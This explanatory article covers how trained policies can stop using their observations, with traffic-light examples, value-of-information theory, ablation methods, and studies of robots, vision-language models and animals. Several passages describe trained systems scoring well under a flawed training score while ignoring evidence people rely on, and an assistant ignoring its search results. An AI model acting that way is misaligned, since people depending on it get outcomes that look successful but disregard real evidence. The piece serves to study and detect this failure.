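# Policies That Stop Attending to Their Observations Under Heavy Optimization Pressure

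## Open-loop and closed-loop policies

In machine learning, a policy is the rule, learned or written, by which a system turns what it has observed into actions or text. A chatbot's policy, for example, maps the whole conversation so far to the next words. A trained system can score well even when its actions no longer depend on evidence that ought to change them. A research assistant built on a language model might run a web search and then give the same answer it would have given whatever the results. A robot might finish a well-practised lift after the object has slipped out of its gripper. Psychologists study a version of this failure in habits that persist after they stop being useful, and machine learning researchers study another in shortcuts, where a model relies on one convenient cue and leaves the rest of its input unused.

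Ordonez, Tromp and colleagues (2023), in *Lights out*, trained a software agent to cross a grid maze. At every step the agent receives an observation, which here is only its own position, and picks one of four moves. The environment returns a reward, a number that scores the step: +1 for reaching the goal, −0.01 for an ordinary move and −0.02 for walking into a wall. Training repeatedly adjusts the policy to increase the expected total reward, with later rewards counting for a little less. Optimization pressure is how far training has pushed the policy toward a higher score, whether through more steps, stronger selection or a narrower set of tasks.

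The reward depends only on outcomes, not on whether the agent uses its position. The maze and the starting square never change, so a fixed list of 34 moves, the length of the shortest route, would earn the full reward without using the observation, provided no move ever misfired. A policy that reads its position can therefore produce exactly the same outcomes, and receive the same score, as one that has memorized the route.

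### The definition

Engineers call a controller closed-loop if it receives an observation at every step and acts on it. An open-loop controller, as Ordonez and colleagues use the term, receives one observation and then takes several actions based on it. This definition is adequate for a machine whose sensors are off, but a stricter one is needed for a policy that has the observation available and might not use it.

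An input channel is one source of information that reaches a policy, such as a camera image, a tool result, a document or a user's stated opinion. Let o stand for what the channel carries at some moment, and h for the rest of the history: earlier observations, the policy's own earlier actions, its instructions and whatever the other channels carry. Write π(a | h, o) for the probability that the policy takes action a. The policy is open-loop with respect to that channel, at h, if

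π(a | h, o) = π(a | h, o′)

for every action a and every pair of observations o and o′ that the channel could carry. If even one pair gives some action different probabilities, the policy is closed-loop there.

Calling a policy open-loop makes little sense without naming the channel. A driver, for example, may ignore the speedometer while watching the road closely. Ordonez and colleagues hid stretches of their maze so that the agent received no position inside them, and trained a recurrent network (one that carries an internal state from step to step) to keep going from the last position it had received and the moves it had made since. Inside a hidden stretch, the agent ran open-loop with respect to its present position and closed-loop with respect to the last visible one. They intended this, because hiding the agent's position does not change the correct route. The method partly worked.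 The longest hidden stretch took 8 steps to cross, and only the agent trained on 7-step sequences reached the goal in close to 34 moves. The team ran each setting three times, which they considered too few for reliable statistics.

Dependence also comes in degrees, and a system that can run without an input may still use it when it is available. *Innate releasing mechanisms and fixed action patterns* (Ronacher, 2019) reviews work on the nerve circuits behind rhythmic movement. When biologists cut off the sensory input of locusts, the circuits kept producing the flight rhythm. In an intact animal, sensory feedback can influence such circuits to varying degrees.

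### A driver at a traffic light

Suppose a traffic light is green 90% of the time and red the other 10%. One driver always goes, and another goes on green and stops on red.

Mutual information is the average number of bits that one variable reveals about another. For the light L and the action A,

I(L; A) = H(A) − H(A | L).

H(A), the entropy of A, is the average uncertainty about the action before anyone knows the colour, and H(A | L) is the uncertainty that remains once they know it. An outcome with probability p contributes −p log₂ p to the entropy. The driver who always goes leaves no uncertainty either way, so the mutual information is 0. The obedient driver goes 90% of the time and stops 10% of the time, which gives

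H(A) = −0.9 log₂ 0.9 − 0.1 log₂ 0.1 ≈ 0.14 + 0.33 = 0.47 bits.

The colour settles what this driver does, so H(A | L) is 0 and the mutual information is the full 0.47 bits. A driver who stops at only half the red lights, at random, comes out at 0.19 bits. (Whether looking is worth the trouble is a separate matter, since that turns on what a delay costs and what a crash costs.)

The 0.47 bits depends on the junction as well as the driver. For the obedient driver at a light that is green 99% of the time, the figure falls to 0.08 bits, although the driving has not changed. If the light stayed green all afternoon, the figure would be zero, the same as for the driver who always goes. The total variation distance avoids this defect by comparing the action probabilities directly. It is half the sum, over all actions, of the absolute difference between an action's probability under green and its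 probability under red. At every junction, it is 1 for the obedient driver, 0.5 for the driver who runs half the reds, and 0 for the driver who always goes.

### Why the definition needs intervention

Mutual information can also overstate how much a policy depends on its observations. Suppose the light runs on a fixed timer, and a commuter who has learned the timing drives by the dashboard clock without looking up. The commuter goes on green and stops on red, so the mutual information between colour and action is 0.47 bits, the same as for the obedient driver. But the colour has no effect on what the commuter does. The two are correlated only because clock time determines both.

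Holding the common cause constant, the usual statistical remedy, fails here because the colour cannot vary at a given clock reading. The mutual information given the clock is therefore zero for both the commuter and the driver who watches the light. Passive records from this junction cannot distinguish the two, but an engineer can do so with a single test by forcing the lamp to red when the timer would show green. The driver who watches the light will stop, and the commuter will drive through.

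The definition therefore fixes h and changes o, even if the resulting combination never occurs in ordinary running. π(a | h, o) must mean the probability of the action when someone sets the observation to o, rather than the frequency of the action in past cases where o occurred. Mutual information becomes a fair measure again if someone sets the observation at random, independently of everything else, and calculates the information separately for each history, since opposite responses in different histories could otherwise cancel out.

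The same problem exists for language models. A model's answer can agree with a document it has just retrieved because the document changed the answer, or because the model learned the fact in training and would have given the same answer anyway. Intervening is easy in software, because an experimenter can run the same policy twice from the same history and change only one input. Practical ablation methods build on this.

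### Randomness is a separate property

Another driver rolls a ten-sided die at every light and stops on a one. This driver stops 10% of the time, as often as the obedient driver, and a log of the actions alone would show 0.47 bits of entropy for each of them. But the die roll is independent of the light, so the mutual information between light and action is zero. The obedient driver responds to every light, and the colour fully determines the action.

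Open-loop and closed-loop language model policies are easy to confuse because sampling changes the wording on every run. In template collapse, a failure that can arise in reinforcement learning, the reasoning varies between samples but no longer depends on the problem.

Biologists who study behaviour make a similar distinction. *Information Theory Opens New Dimensions in Experimental Studies of Animal Behaviour* defines a fixed action pattern as an unlearned sequence of movements that an external stimulus triggers and that is "relatively unaffected by feedback". A modal action pattern is similar but allows for individual variation. Two animals may therefore perform a sequence differently yet be equally insensitive to feedback.

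### The goose and the wasp

The standard example of a fixed action pattern is egg-rolling in the greylag goose, which Konrad Lorenz and Niko Tinbergen described in *Taxis and instinctive behaviour pattern in egg-rolling by the Greylag goose* (1938). A goose that sees an egg outside her nest stretches out her neck, places her beak over the egg and rolls it back, moving her beak from side to side to keep it from slipping away. If someone takes the egg away mid-roll, she continues the motion as if the egg were still there, through to tucking it under her, as *Simplification, Innateness, and the Absorption of Meaning from Context* describes.

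Taking the egg away is an intervention, so no common cause can explain the result. The backward pull looks open-loop with respect to the feel of the egg, but the goose still responds to the egg in other ways. While the egg is there, her sideways movements follow its drift, and "taxis" in the paper's title refers to this orienting component. If the egg rolls off, she returns to the nest, sees the egg still lying outside and starts again, according to Psych Web's *The Contributions of Konrad Lorenz*. So the pull continues without the egg within a single attempt, but whether she tries again depends on seeing the egg.

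Cziko, in *The Emergence of Instinct*, doubts that even a single attempt can be wholly preset, because the distance to the egg and the ground in between vary from one attempt to the next. Field results from a related species fit this view. In *Egg retrieval by Blue Geese*, Prevett and Prevett (1973) tested 42 females, and all of them got eggs back into the nest, some through thick clumps of dwarf birch and some over nest lips up to 18 cm high. One female failed 13 times in 10 minutes to get an egg over a 12 cm rise, but the egg was in the nest the next day. The Prevetts watched the rolling itself in only a few cases, so their evidence for adjustment during the movement is indirect.

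The goose might continue without the egg even if she had been using closed-loop control to regulate its pressure against her bill. In Mindreadings' online demonstration *Fixed Action Pattern*, a person uses a mouse to keep a cursor on target until the link between mouse and cursor suddenly breaks. The person continues the old movements for some time, and so does a simulated closed-loop controller. The definition covers every pair of observations, and egg versus no egg is only one pair. If the goose pulled differently with a heavier egg, she would be closed-loop with respect to pressure even though she continues with no egg. However, she completes the entire movement, including the tuck, which somewhat favours Lorenz's interpretation because a lag in reacting would probably end sooner.

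The digger wasp *Sphex* is even better known for blind routine, though the reputation is less deserved. The female drags a paralysed cricket to her burrow, leaves it on the threshold, goes inside, comes out and pulls the cricket in. If an experimenter moves the cricket a few inches while she is inside, she brings it back to the threshold and goes in again without it. The French naturalist Henri Fabre reported in 1879 that he had done this to one wasp forty times, always with the same result. The philosopher Daniel Dennett and the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter made the story famous, and Hofstadter coined "sphexish" for behaviour that seems intelligent but is mechanical.

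*The Sphex story* (Keijzer, 2013) traced the anecdote to its origin and found that the evidence had been mixed from the start. Fabre found another colony of the same species where a wasp dragged the cricket straight in after two or three trials, and her neighbours sooner or later did the same. The American entomologists George and Elizabeth Peckham saw a wasp of a related species break the routine on three separate days, after seven repeats at most. A popular biology book of 1931 reported both Fabre's result and the Peckhams'. The retelling that cognitive scientists quote, by the engineer D. E. Wooldridge in 1963, kept Fabre's forty repeats but left out the Peckhams' result.

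Later tests gave mixed results. In a 1985 study, Jane Brockmann moved the prey of each of 31 wasps to as many as 15 different places. Twelve wasps repeated the visit all 15 times, ten broke the loop, five gave up looking for the prey, and four did not finish for other reasons. These wasps often get stuck, then, but the story is wrong as a general claim about them.

Even Fabre's most stubborn wasp was open-loop only in a narrow sense. Each time she found the cricket gone, she fetched it from where he had put it, so her actions depended on where it was, but not on whether she had already been inside the burrow. The repeated visit may also be useful. Keijzer reports that Walter Teschner watched *Ammophila* wasps use the trip inside to turn round before grabbing the prey, so skipping the trip would mean learning a new movement. Brockmann thought the repetition was almost certainly an adaptive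 response to prey that easily gets stuck in the entrance.

Experiments on *Ammophila* also provided a much cleaner test of input dependence. One species stocks several nests over a number of days and visits each nest without prey before bringing more caterpillars. Lorenz (1978), in *Vergleichende Verhaltensforschung*, quotes the ethologist Baerends, who replaced the natural nests with plaster ones that he could open and changed the contents just before one of these visits without prey. When he removed the larva, the wasp abandoned the nest for good. When he replaced an unhatched egg with a larva, she soon brought fresh caterpillars. When he added extra caterpillars, she brought far fewer than usual or stopped bringing them.

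## When a policy should respond to what it observes

Baerends's wasps benefited from inspecting their nests because the contents determined whether another caterpillar would feed a larva or go to waste. If the right number of caterpillars had been the same whatever the nest held, inspecting it would have gained them nothing. Decision theorists call this benefit the value of information, which is the gain in expected payoff from choosing an action after seeing an observation instead of before.

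### Free information never lowers the expected payoff

Let U(a) be the payoff of action a, which depends on facts the chooser does not know, and let o be an observation that bears on those facts. Someone who must act without seeing o can do no better than max_a E[U(a)]. Someone who sees o first can pick the best action for each observation. Averaged over the possible observations, this earns at least as much:

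E[max_a E(U(a) | o)] ≥ max_a E[U(a)].

The value of information is the left side minus the right.

To prove that it is never negative, let a* be the best action without looking. That action is still available after looking, so for every o

max_a E(U(a) | o) ≥ E(U(a*) | o).

Averaging over o turns the right side into E[U(a*)], the best expected payoff without the observation. The two sides are equal only if some single action is best, or ties for best, whatever the observation is. Ahmed and Salow, in *Don't Look Now*, compare this to a government that wants to maximize national income and can do at least as well by picking the best tax regime for each state separately as by using one regime for the whole country.

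The statistician I. J. Good published the proof in 1967 in answer to the philosopher A. J. Ayer, who had asked why anyone should prefer a probability based on more evidence to one based on less. *Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence* (Torsell, 2024) traces the idea to an unpublished note by Frank Ramsey and a 1931 paper by Hosiasson, a Polish logician. Good also covered evidence the chooser already has, by treating it as a record and each consultation of that record as another observation. So an agent that has already run a web search can't justify ignoring the results by the effort the search took, only by the effort of reading them.

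Blackwell (1951), in *Comparison of Experiments*, had proved more generally that one observation is more informative than another whenever adding random noise to the first could produce the second. "More informative" here means that, in every decision problem, the first observation allows every result that the second allows. Replacing an observation with a blank screen is an extreme case of adding noise, so any observation is at least as informative as none. Blackwell also proved the converse for problems with two possible states, such as red and green. So any observation correlated with the colour of a light is worth having under some set of payoffs, even if it is worthless under the present ones.

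Good's result assumes that looking uses up no money, time or opportunities, and that it doesn't change the payoffs or the facts. It also assumes that the chooser knows how far to trust the observation, updates its probabilities accordingly and then takes the action with the highest expected payoff. Schwarz's *Counterexamples to Good's Theorem* gives an example in which looking changes the payoffs. A reader is choosing between a crime novel and a biography. A free plot summary would spoil the novel, so the reader does better to choose without it.

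### Payoffs at the traffic light

The traffic light from the previous section is green 90% of the time. Suppose going on green earns 1, going on red earns −20, and stopping earns 0. Always going yields 0.9 × 1 − 0.1 × 20 = −1.1 per junction on average, while obeying the light yields 0.9. The best policy that ignores the light is to stop every time, which yields 0, so the value of seeing the light is 0.9.

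Now suppose that going on red scores 0 in training instead of −20, perhaps because the designers' simulator has no cross traffic.

| Policy | Information between light and action | Real payoff | Training score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Obey the light | 0.47 bits | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Run half the reds | 0.19 bits | −0.1 | 0.9 |
| Always go | 0 bits | −1.1 | 0.9 |
| Always stop | 0 bits | 0 | 0 |

Any policy that goes on green gets a training score of 0.9, whatever it does on red. Obeying the light and always going therefore score the same, and training gives no reason to look at the light. Good's inequality holds with equality, because going is now a best action for both colours. A policy that always goes is already optimal by the training score, so further training on that score will not correct it, even though it loses 1.1 per junction in real traffic.

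Much of what follows about trained systems depends on this gap between an observation's value to the people who rely on a policy and its value under the training score. The training score can still give the observation some value. If it deducts c for going on red, looking is worth 0.1c per junction. This value stops rising at 0.9, when c reaches 9 and always stopping becomes the best blind policy. With a deduction of 0.1, obeying the light is worth only 0.01 per junction. The driver who obeys has the same 0.47 bits of mutual information in every case, so we cannot tell from that figure whether the information is worth anything.

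### The most that a bit of information can buy

Touchette and Lloyd found a limit on the benefit of looking that involves no payoffs. In *Information-Theoretic Limits of Control*, they consider a controller that tries to bring an uncertain system into a definite state. Let X be the state of the system before the controller acts, X′ the state afterwards, and C the setting that the controller chooses. The controller succeeds to the extent that it reduces the system's entropy from H(X) to H(X′). Touchette and Lloyd proved that

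ΔH_closed ≤ ΔH_open + I(X; C).

Here ΔH_closed is the reduction in uncertainty that a controller achieves with feedback, ΔH_open is the largest reduction possible without feedback, and I(X; C) is the information the controller has gathered about the system. With each bit it gathers, the controller can therefore remove at most one extra bit of uncertainty.

Once the controller has chosen a setting, it acts on the remaining uncertainty, H(X | C), just as an open-loop controller would. It can remove at most ΔH_open from that, so H(X′ | C) is at least H(X | C) − ΔH_open. H(X′) is at least H(X′ | C). Subtracting H(X′) from H(X) then gives the bound, because H(X) − H(X | C) is I(X; C). The argument works only if ΔH_open is the maximum over all starting distributions, not just the actual one, as Touchette and Lloyd point out in the longer *Information-theoretic approach to the study of control systems*.

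The simplest example is a single bit that is equally likely to be 0 or 1, and a controller that can either leave it alone or flip it. Neither action makes the bit more predictable if the controller chooses without reading it. A controller that reads the bit and flips every 1 always ends with 0, which removes the full bit of uncertainty. If the sensor is wrong 10% of the time, the controller gathers 0.53 bits of information and removes 0.53 bits of uncertainty. The bound is a maximum, and a controller may not reach it. If the bit is 1 only 10% of the time to begin with, the controller gathers 0.21 bits from the same sensor, but flipping whenever the sensor reads 1 removes no uncertainty, because the bit still ends up as 1 in 10% of cases.

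The bound also gives a minimum for how much information a controller has gathered. If a controller leaves a system two bits more predictable than any blind controller could, it must have gathered at least two bits about the system. Success at a task that a blind controller can also manage, such as the fixed maze of *Lights out*, does not show that a controller gathered any information. By contrast, Touchette and Lloyd study a chaotic equation whose values spread apart at every step under all the settings they allow. A blind controller cannot hold this system in place, so any controller that does must be using its observations.

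### Response incentives

*Agent Incentives* (Everitt, Carey and colleagues, 2021) presents a way to find which facts an optimal policy might have to respond to when the exact payoffs are unknown. The method uses a causal influence diagram, a graph whose arrows run from causes to effects, with special nodes for the decision and the payoff. Arrows into the decision mark what the policy observes. A fact has a response incentive if every optimal policy responds to it, meaning that intervening to change the fact would change the decision in at least some circumstances. For example, designers may want a system to have a response incentive on its shutdown button, so that it stops when someone presses the button.

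The definition requires every optimal policy to respond to the observation. With the real payoffs, obeying the traffic light is the only optimal policy, so the colour has a response incentive. The faulty training score makes always going optimal too, which removes the incentive even though some optimal policies still obey the light.

To test the diagram, the analyst first deletes the arrow to the decision from any observation that can add no information about the payoff once the decision and the other observations are known. If no chain of arrows then leads from a fact to the decision, no choice of numbers can create a response incentive on that fact. If a chain remains, some choice of numbers would create one, but the actual numbers might not. The traffic light has the same diagram under both scores because the colour affects the value of going in both. An engineer can therefore use the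 diagram to rule out a response incentive, but must check the payoffs to confirm one. Everitt and colleagues note that the diagrams do not show how strong an incentive is, and that the analyst must already know the causal relationships.

A policy can have an incentive to respond to something it never sees. In one of their examples, a university trains a model to predict applicants' grades from their high school and gender. Race is assumed to influence which school a student attends, the school to affect later grades, and gender to affect neither. An optimal predictor can then ignore gender, but it may have to respond to race, through the school, even though race is not an input. Removing the school from the inputs removes this incentive. The problem is the reverse of the one at the traffic light, because the score rewards the predictor for using information the university wants it to ignore.

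### When ignoring an observation is right

An observation can be redundant. The commuter who relies on the dashboard clock earns the full 0.9 while the timer is accurate, and checking the lamp would add nothing. Neither the clock nor the lamp then has a response incentive, because an optimal policy can use either one and ignore the other. Ignoring the lamp is reasonable as long as the timer stays accurate. If a power cut resets the timer, the lamp becomes valuable, but a commuter who has stopped looking at it will not notice the change. Many learned systems are in this position because their training data contains redundant cues.

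Using an observation can also cost more than it is worth. At the traffic light, a driver should pay up to 0.9 per junction to see the colour and no more. Economists call this kind of economy rational inattention, and Christopher Sims gave it a mathematical form by treating attention as a channel that can carry only so many bits. Lai and Gershman (2024), in *Human decision making balances reward maximization and policy compression*, apply the idea to policies. They measure a policy's complexity by the mutual information between states and actions, and show that the best policy within a fixed limit on complexity has the form

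π(a | s) ∝ P(a) exp[βQ(s, a)],

where Q(s, a) is the expected reward for action a in state s, P(a) is how often the policy takes that action overall, and β rises with the available capacity. When β is large, reward in the current state dominates. When β is close to 0, the policy takes its usual actions in the usual proportions whatever the state, and so becomes open-loop.

Lai and Gershman tested this on 200 people recruited online, who learned by trial and error which of three keys to press for each of several images. As the theory predicts, people were biased towards the keys they pressed most often overall. The bias was stronger when several images shared a correct key, and time pressure increased it further. Liu, Gershman and Bari (2025) found that the mental effort a policy requires grows faster than linearly with its complexity, and a quadratic function fit their data best. People seem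 to ignore information fairly systematically, partly because using it takes effort.

A penalty for using information matters far more when the training score is faulty. Under the real rewards, the penalty would have to reach 0.9 per junction to justify not looking. Under the score that counts going on red as 0, always going ties for the maximum without using any information, so even the smallest penalty makes it the best policy. Some researchers impose such a penalty on purpose. *Robust Predictable Control* (2021) describes agents that use as few bits of their input as possible, and points out that if an agent ignores 99.9% of the bits, corrupting one at random will probably not change its behaviour. This is an advantage if the agent still uses the bits that show the red light.

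Some observations deserve little trust. Imagine a driver who sees the light through fog and reads its colour correctly with probability q, whichever colour it is. Going only on an apparent green yields

0.9q − 20 × 0.1(1 − q) = 2.9q − 2

per junction, which is better than always stopping only if q is above about 0.69. At 80% accuracy the reading is worth 0.32. At 65% it is worth nothing, although it still correlates with the colour, and the driver should stop every time. If going on red cost 9 instead of 20, the same 65% reading would be worth 0.27, which fits Blackwell's result that an informative observation always has a use under some payoffs.

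These figures assume that the driver knows how thick the fog is. A driver who takes the 65% reading at face value loses about 0.12 per junction and would do better to ignore it and always brake. This doesn't contradict Good's result, which covers only choosers who give the evidence its proper weight. Similarly, a language model may do better to ignore a false document in its prompt.

Ahmed and Salow argue that looking can mislead even a careful observer who knows the limits of their own eyesight. Their example is a dial with 60 unmarked positions, where a glance narrows the hand's location to three neighbouring positions. The observer can pay 60 cents for a bet that returns $1 if the position is odd, or for a similar bet on even. If the hand is at 53, the glance leaves 52, 53 and 54. Two of these are even, so the observer bets on even and loses. The same happens wherever the hand is, so the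 observer would do better not to look. The example works only if the observer cannot tell exactly which three positions remain, because otherwise they would know that the hand was on the middle one. Philosophers dispute whether evidence can work like that, so this is a weaker reason than fog for ignoring an observation.

Ignorance can also commit a player to a move that others can rely on. Wheeler's *Less Is More for Bayesians, Too* discusses a game by the economist Martin Osborne in which being informed hurts a player. The world is in one of two equally likely states. If neither player knows which, Player 2 has a safe move that is best on average, so Player 1 can count on it and cooperate, and both earn 2. If Player 2 learns the state and Player 1 knows this, a different move becomes tempting in each state. Player 1 expects Player 2 to take the tempting move and plays defensively, which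 leaves Player 2 with at most 1.5 and possibly close to nothing.

A promise to ignore the state would not help, because Player 2 would gain by breaking it as soon as Player 1 cooperated. Player 2 must be unable to use the information, and Player 1 must know that. A policy that is open-loop by design could meet both conditions if others can check that it is. However, the benefit comes entirely from how the other player reacts, so it does not apply to a robot that ignores a dropped object or an assistant that ignores its search results when no one changes their behavior in response.

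### Would a well-optimized policy ignore useful evidence?

Good's theorem implies that an ideal chooser with the right payoffs and free observations would never ignore useful evidence, because doing so would lower its expected payoff. Training often violates the premises of this argument, so heavy training alone does not guarantee that a policy will use the evidence it observes.

The argument does not distinguish between two meanings of "useful." Evidence about the light is useful to the people in the car, but training responds only to the score. When what helps people differs from what raises the score, as when the score counts going on red as 0, a perfectly optimized policy can still ignore evidence that people need. This is the argument's most serious flaw, because more training does not fix the problem.

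Even an accurate score helps only if training includes enough cases where the observation changes the best action. Suppose going on red costs the full 20, but only one light in 10,000 is red. Obeying earns 0.9999 per junction and always going earns 0.9979, a difference of 0.002. A training run of 1,000 junctions has about a 90% chance of containing no red lights, in which case the two policies score the same. A run of 100,000 junctions would include about ten red lights, so more training helps here. More training would not help if the training junctions had no red lights, or if a clock always predicted them.

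The argument also assumes that a policy can use evidence without limit or penalty. A limit on capacity acts much like a penalty for using evidence, as in Lai and Gershman's model. A policy under such a limit will ignore the observations that add least to its score, which may not be the ones that matter least when the policy is in use. For example, responding to a rare red light adds little to the average score, even when missing it would be fatal.

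A policy can also ignore useful observations because training failed to find the best policy. Good's chooser takes the best action after each observation, whereas a training algorithm has to find a good policy by trying actions and adjusting to the results. A learner that loses 20 points for going on an early red, before it can tell the colours apart, may stop going altogether. It then earns 0 at every junction and never learns that going on green earns points. This policy is not well optimized, however long training has lasted, even though the score is correct and the evidence is valuable.

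Finally, evidence can become more useful after training ends. A driver who trains in fog and reads the light correctly 65% of the time is right to learn to ignore it and always stop. On a clear day the light is worth 0.9 per junction, but a driver whose policy is now fixed will still stop every time.

When a policy ignores evidence that matters, the remedy depends on which premise failed. Longer training can help if the decisive cases were rare or the search got stuck, provided the policy still meets those cases and tries different actions in them. If using the observation doesn't improve the score, or another cue always makes it unnecessary, the designers have to change the score or the training cases. Extra optimization pressure may then make the policy worse, because even a small penalty for using the observation tends to train away any dependence on it that the policy started with.

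## Testing which inputs a policy uses

Before choosing a remedy, an engineer has to find out whether the policy ignores the observation. The score alone is not enough to determine this, so the engineer has to change the input and see how the policy responds, as Baerends did with the wasps' nests. Machine learning researchers call this channel ablation: removing, scrambling or replacing one input channel while leaving the others unchanged.

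There are five common ways to test which inputs a policy uses, and they measure different things. These differences matter most when nothing changes in a test.

### Five kinds of ablation

The simplest method is to leave an input out or replace it with zeros or a blank image. Foley, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *Inroads into Autonomous Network Defence using Explained Reinforcement Learning*, did this to software agents that defend a simulated factory's computer network. The agents collect only penalties, so the best possible total is 0. One agent averaged about −18 with all its inputs, −781 without the information on which machines the attacker had broken into, and −45 without the information on which machines the attacker had scanned. So this agent depended heavily on the first input and somewhat on the second.

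If deleting a channel changes nothing, the policy can get the same result without it. This doesn't prove that the policy is open-loop, because it might read the channel when it is available and fall back on something else when it is blank. A deletion test also compares a blank channel only with the values the channel happened to carry during the test, while the definition of open-loop covers every value it could carry.

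Adding noise to an input channel, or deleting part of it, shows how much of its detail a policy needs. In *Seeing without Looking*, Lan, Walter and colleagues (2026) studied vision-language models, which take images and text as input and answer in text. These models convert an image into a few hundred or more pieces called tokens. When the researchers deleted a random 75% of the tokens, two models lost only about 3% of their accuracy at saying whether an object was in the picture. If performance barely changes, the policy doesn't need the detail that was removed. It may still need the rest, and as Lan and colleagues point out, each remaining token may carry information about other parts of the image.

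Permutation replaces the channel's values with values from other episodes, which are realistic but unrelated to the current situation. If the score doesn't fall, the policy's success doesn't depend on the channel matching the situation. However, a shuffled value is often the same as the real one. At the traffic light, shuffling changes the colour in only 18% of cases (2 × 0.9 × 0.1). Under the faulty training score, which counts going on red as 0, the obedient driver's score falls from 0.9 to 0.81. A small experiment could miss this drop, even though the driver follows the colour every time.

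A counterfactual swap avoids this problem by using a realistic replacement that calls for a different action, such as a red light in place of a green one. If the action stays the same, the policy is ignoring that difference in that situation. This is the most worrying null result of the five, because the policy should have acted differently. But the result covers only the pair of inputs tested, and the replacement must actually call for a different action. *PSF-Med* (2026) describes a test that gives a medical model another patient's image and records whether the answer changes. If both patients have clear lungs, the answer should stay the same.

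*Teaching Vision-Language Models to Decline* (Ahmed, Miah and colleagues, 2026) measures how much a model's answer probabilities change when one image is swapped for another that could accompany the same question, averaged over many such pairs. The result is zero only if the model is open-loop with respect to the image. Researchers have similarly swapped a robot's goal and the replies a medical model receives to its questions. Psychologists do something similar when they change the value of the food an animal has learned to work for.

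The last method is to train a new policy without the channel. If the new policy does just as well, the task doesn't require the channel, though the original policy may still depend on it. For example, the fixed maze of *Lights out* can be solved without knowing the agent's position, but an agent that received its position during training might be unable to navigate without it.

### Two studies of robots

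Robot designers use these tests to decide which sensors to include. In *Observation Space Matters*, Kim and Ha (2020) trained a policy with dropout to make a simulated one-legged robot hop forwards. Dropout blanks randomly chosen inputs so that the policy can't rely too heavily on any one of them. The researchers then replaced one observation at a time with a random value from the range seen during training and compared the scores. They call this the dropout-permutation test.

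With a dropout rate of 10%, the policy scored 1051. Randomizing the robot's horizontal speed cut the score to 529, so the policy was using that input. Randomizing the robot's horizontal position raised the score to 1451. Horizontal position is how far the robot has already travelled, which is irrelevant to how it should hop.

The result depends on the amount of dropout. With 1% dropout, the policy came to depend on its horizontal position even though the task didn't require it. It scored 2685, and randomizing the position cut this to 983, but a policy that Kim and Ha trained without the position or dropout scored 3385. Heavier dropout showed that the position was unnecessary, but the policy tested was much weaker than anyone would want to deploy.

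Wallin, Wiberg and Servin (2024), in *Multi-log grasping using reinforcement learning and virtual visual servoing*, compared three tests on one task. Their simulated forestry crane picks up logs from a pile using a depth camera (which measures distance), a greyscale camera and 16 other readings. The crane succeeded in 95% of attempts.

First, they retrained the crane with each camera removed in turn. Training consisted of lessons of increasing difficulty, and they counted how many the crane passed in 20 million steps, including repeats of the final lesson. It passed 91 on average with both cameras, 47 without the greyscale camera, and 10 without the depth camera. By this measure, the depth camera mattered more. The size of the gap is uncertain because each average comes from five training runs that varied widely, and the team had tuned the training for the version with both cameras.

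Next, they took the finished policy and added noise to one input at a time while the crane was working. Finally, they added noise to recordings of 1,000 earlier attempts and calculated how much the policy's actions would have changed. In both tests, noise in the greyscale camera had the larger effect. The team suggests that the depth camera may matter more for getting through the lessons, while the finished policy relies more on the greyscale camera.

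The test on recordings comes closest to the definition of input dependence, because it holds the history fixed and changes only one observation. When the crane is moving, a noisy image changes its first action, which changes all its later observations. Unlike a single score, the recordings also showed which actions depended on which camera. The crane used the greyscale image to position and align its grapple and to time the closing, and the depth image mostly to time the closing. But neither noise test allows a perfectly fair comparison between inputs, because no amount of noise in a camera is equivalent to a given amount in a weight sensor.

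Wallin and colleagues also withheld the angle of the target log so that the crane would have to learn it from the cameras. When they supplied the angle, the crane passed 19 lessons instead of 91.

### When deletion and a swap disagree

Three drivers face the traffic light. Each has a clock that matches the light's timer and receives the faulty training score. The first driver obeys the lamp and uses the clock only if the lamp is dark. The second goes when the lamp is lit in either colour and stops if it is dark. The third follows the clock and never looks at the lamp.

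An engineer runs two tests on a traffic light. In the deletion test, the engineer switches off the bulb while the timer and the traffic continue as before. In the swap test, the engineer makes the light show red when the timer calls for green.

| Driver | Normal score | Score with the lamp dark | Action when green becomes red |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lamp first, then clock | 0.9 | 0.9 | Stops |
| Any lit lamp | 0.9 | 0 | Goes |
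| Clock only | 0.9 | 0.9 | Goes |

The deletion test indicates that only the second driver uses the lamp, while the swap indicates that only the first does. The second driver responds only to whether the lamp is lit, so it would drive through every red light. The first driver would do the right thing if the timer and the lamp stopped matching, but the deletion test doesn't detect this because the clock makes the lamp redundant. Deleting the clock alone wouldn't hurt this driver's performance either. To find redundant channels, the engineer has to delete them together.

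Real vision-language models show a milder version of the second driver's failure. Lan and colleagues asked seven models whether a particular object, such as a baseball glove, was in a picture. Without the image, every model's accuracy fell close to chance, so they were all using the image in some way. The team then edited the pictures to replace the object with an unrelated one. Six of the models still said the original object was there in 27% to 63% of cases, down from 93% to 99% before the edit. They were responding partly to the object and partly to the surrounding scene.

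An image also contains redundant evidence about its contents. When Lan and colleagues blacked out the exact shape of the object, which left its silhouette and surroundings visible, the models still reported the object in 67% to 94% of cases. Blacking out the whole rectangle around it reduced the range to 44% to 84%.

Counting only the final answers misses some of the effect. Lan and colleagues also measured the log probability of "yes" minus that of "no". This margin shrank when they covered or replaced the object, even in cases where "yes" remained the more likely answer. Comparing the action probabilities, as the total variation distance does, detects such changes.

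The opposite mistake is to attribute every change to the channel's content, when the intervention itself may have disturbed the policy. *What Keeps Vision-Language Models Looking at the Image?* (2026) describes controls for this in an experiment that replaces a model's internal record of an image with the record of an edited image that has a different answer to a counting question. One control replaces the record with an identical copy, which left every output unchanged. Another uses an edited image with the same count, so any change in the answer must have a cause other than the count.

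*Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network* (Mini, Grietzer and colleagues, 2023) shows that such controls can matter. The paper studies a policy that looks for cheese in a maze, and identifies eleven internal channels that track where the cheese is. Replacing the activity in these channels with activity from a maze where the cheese was elsewhere changed the policy's preferred move in 40% of cases. Using activity from a different maze with the cheese in the same place still changed it in 11%, so some of the 40% probably had nothing to do with the cheese's location. Moving the cheese itself redirected the policy more reliably than editing all eleven channels, which suggests that other parts of the network track it too.

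### Messages that nobody uses

Researchers studying emergent communication, in which software agents develop their own signals, face a similar problem. In *On the Pitfalls of Measuring Emergent Communication*, Lowe, Foerster and colleagues (2019) distinguish positive signalling, where an agent's messages are statistically related to what it observes or does, from positive listening, where the messages change the behaviour of the agent receiving them.

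Lowe and colleagues trained pairs of agents on a simple game. In each round, both agents see a new table of payoffs, exchange messages and then act. The agents seemed to be communicating. In the smallest game, the mutual information between an agent's message and its own next action was 0.202.

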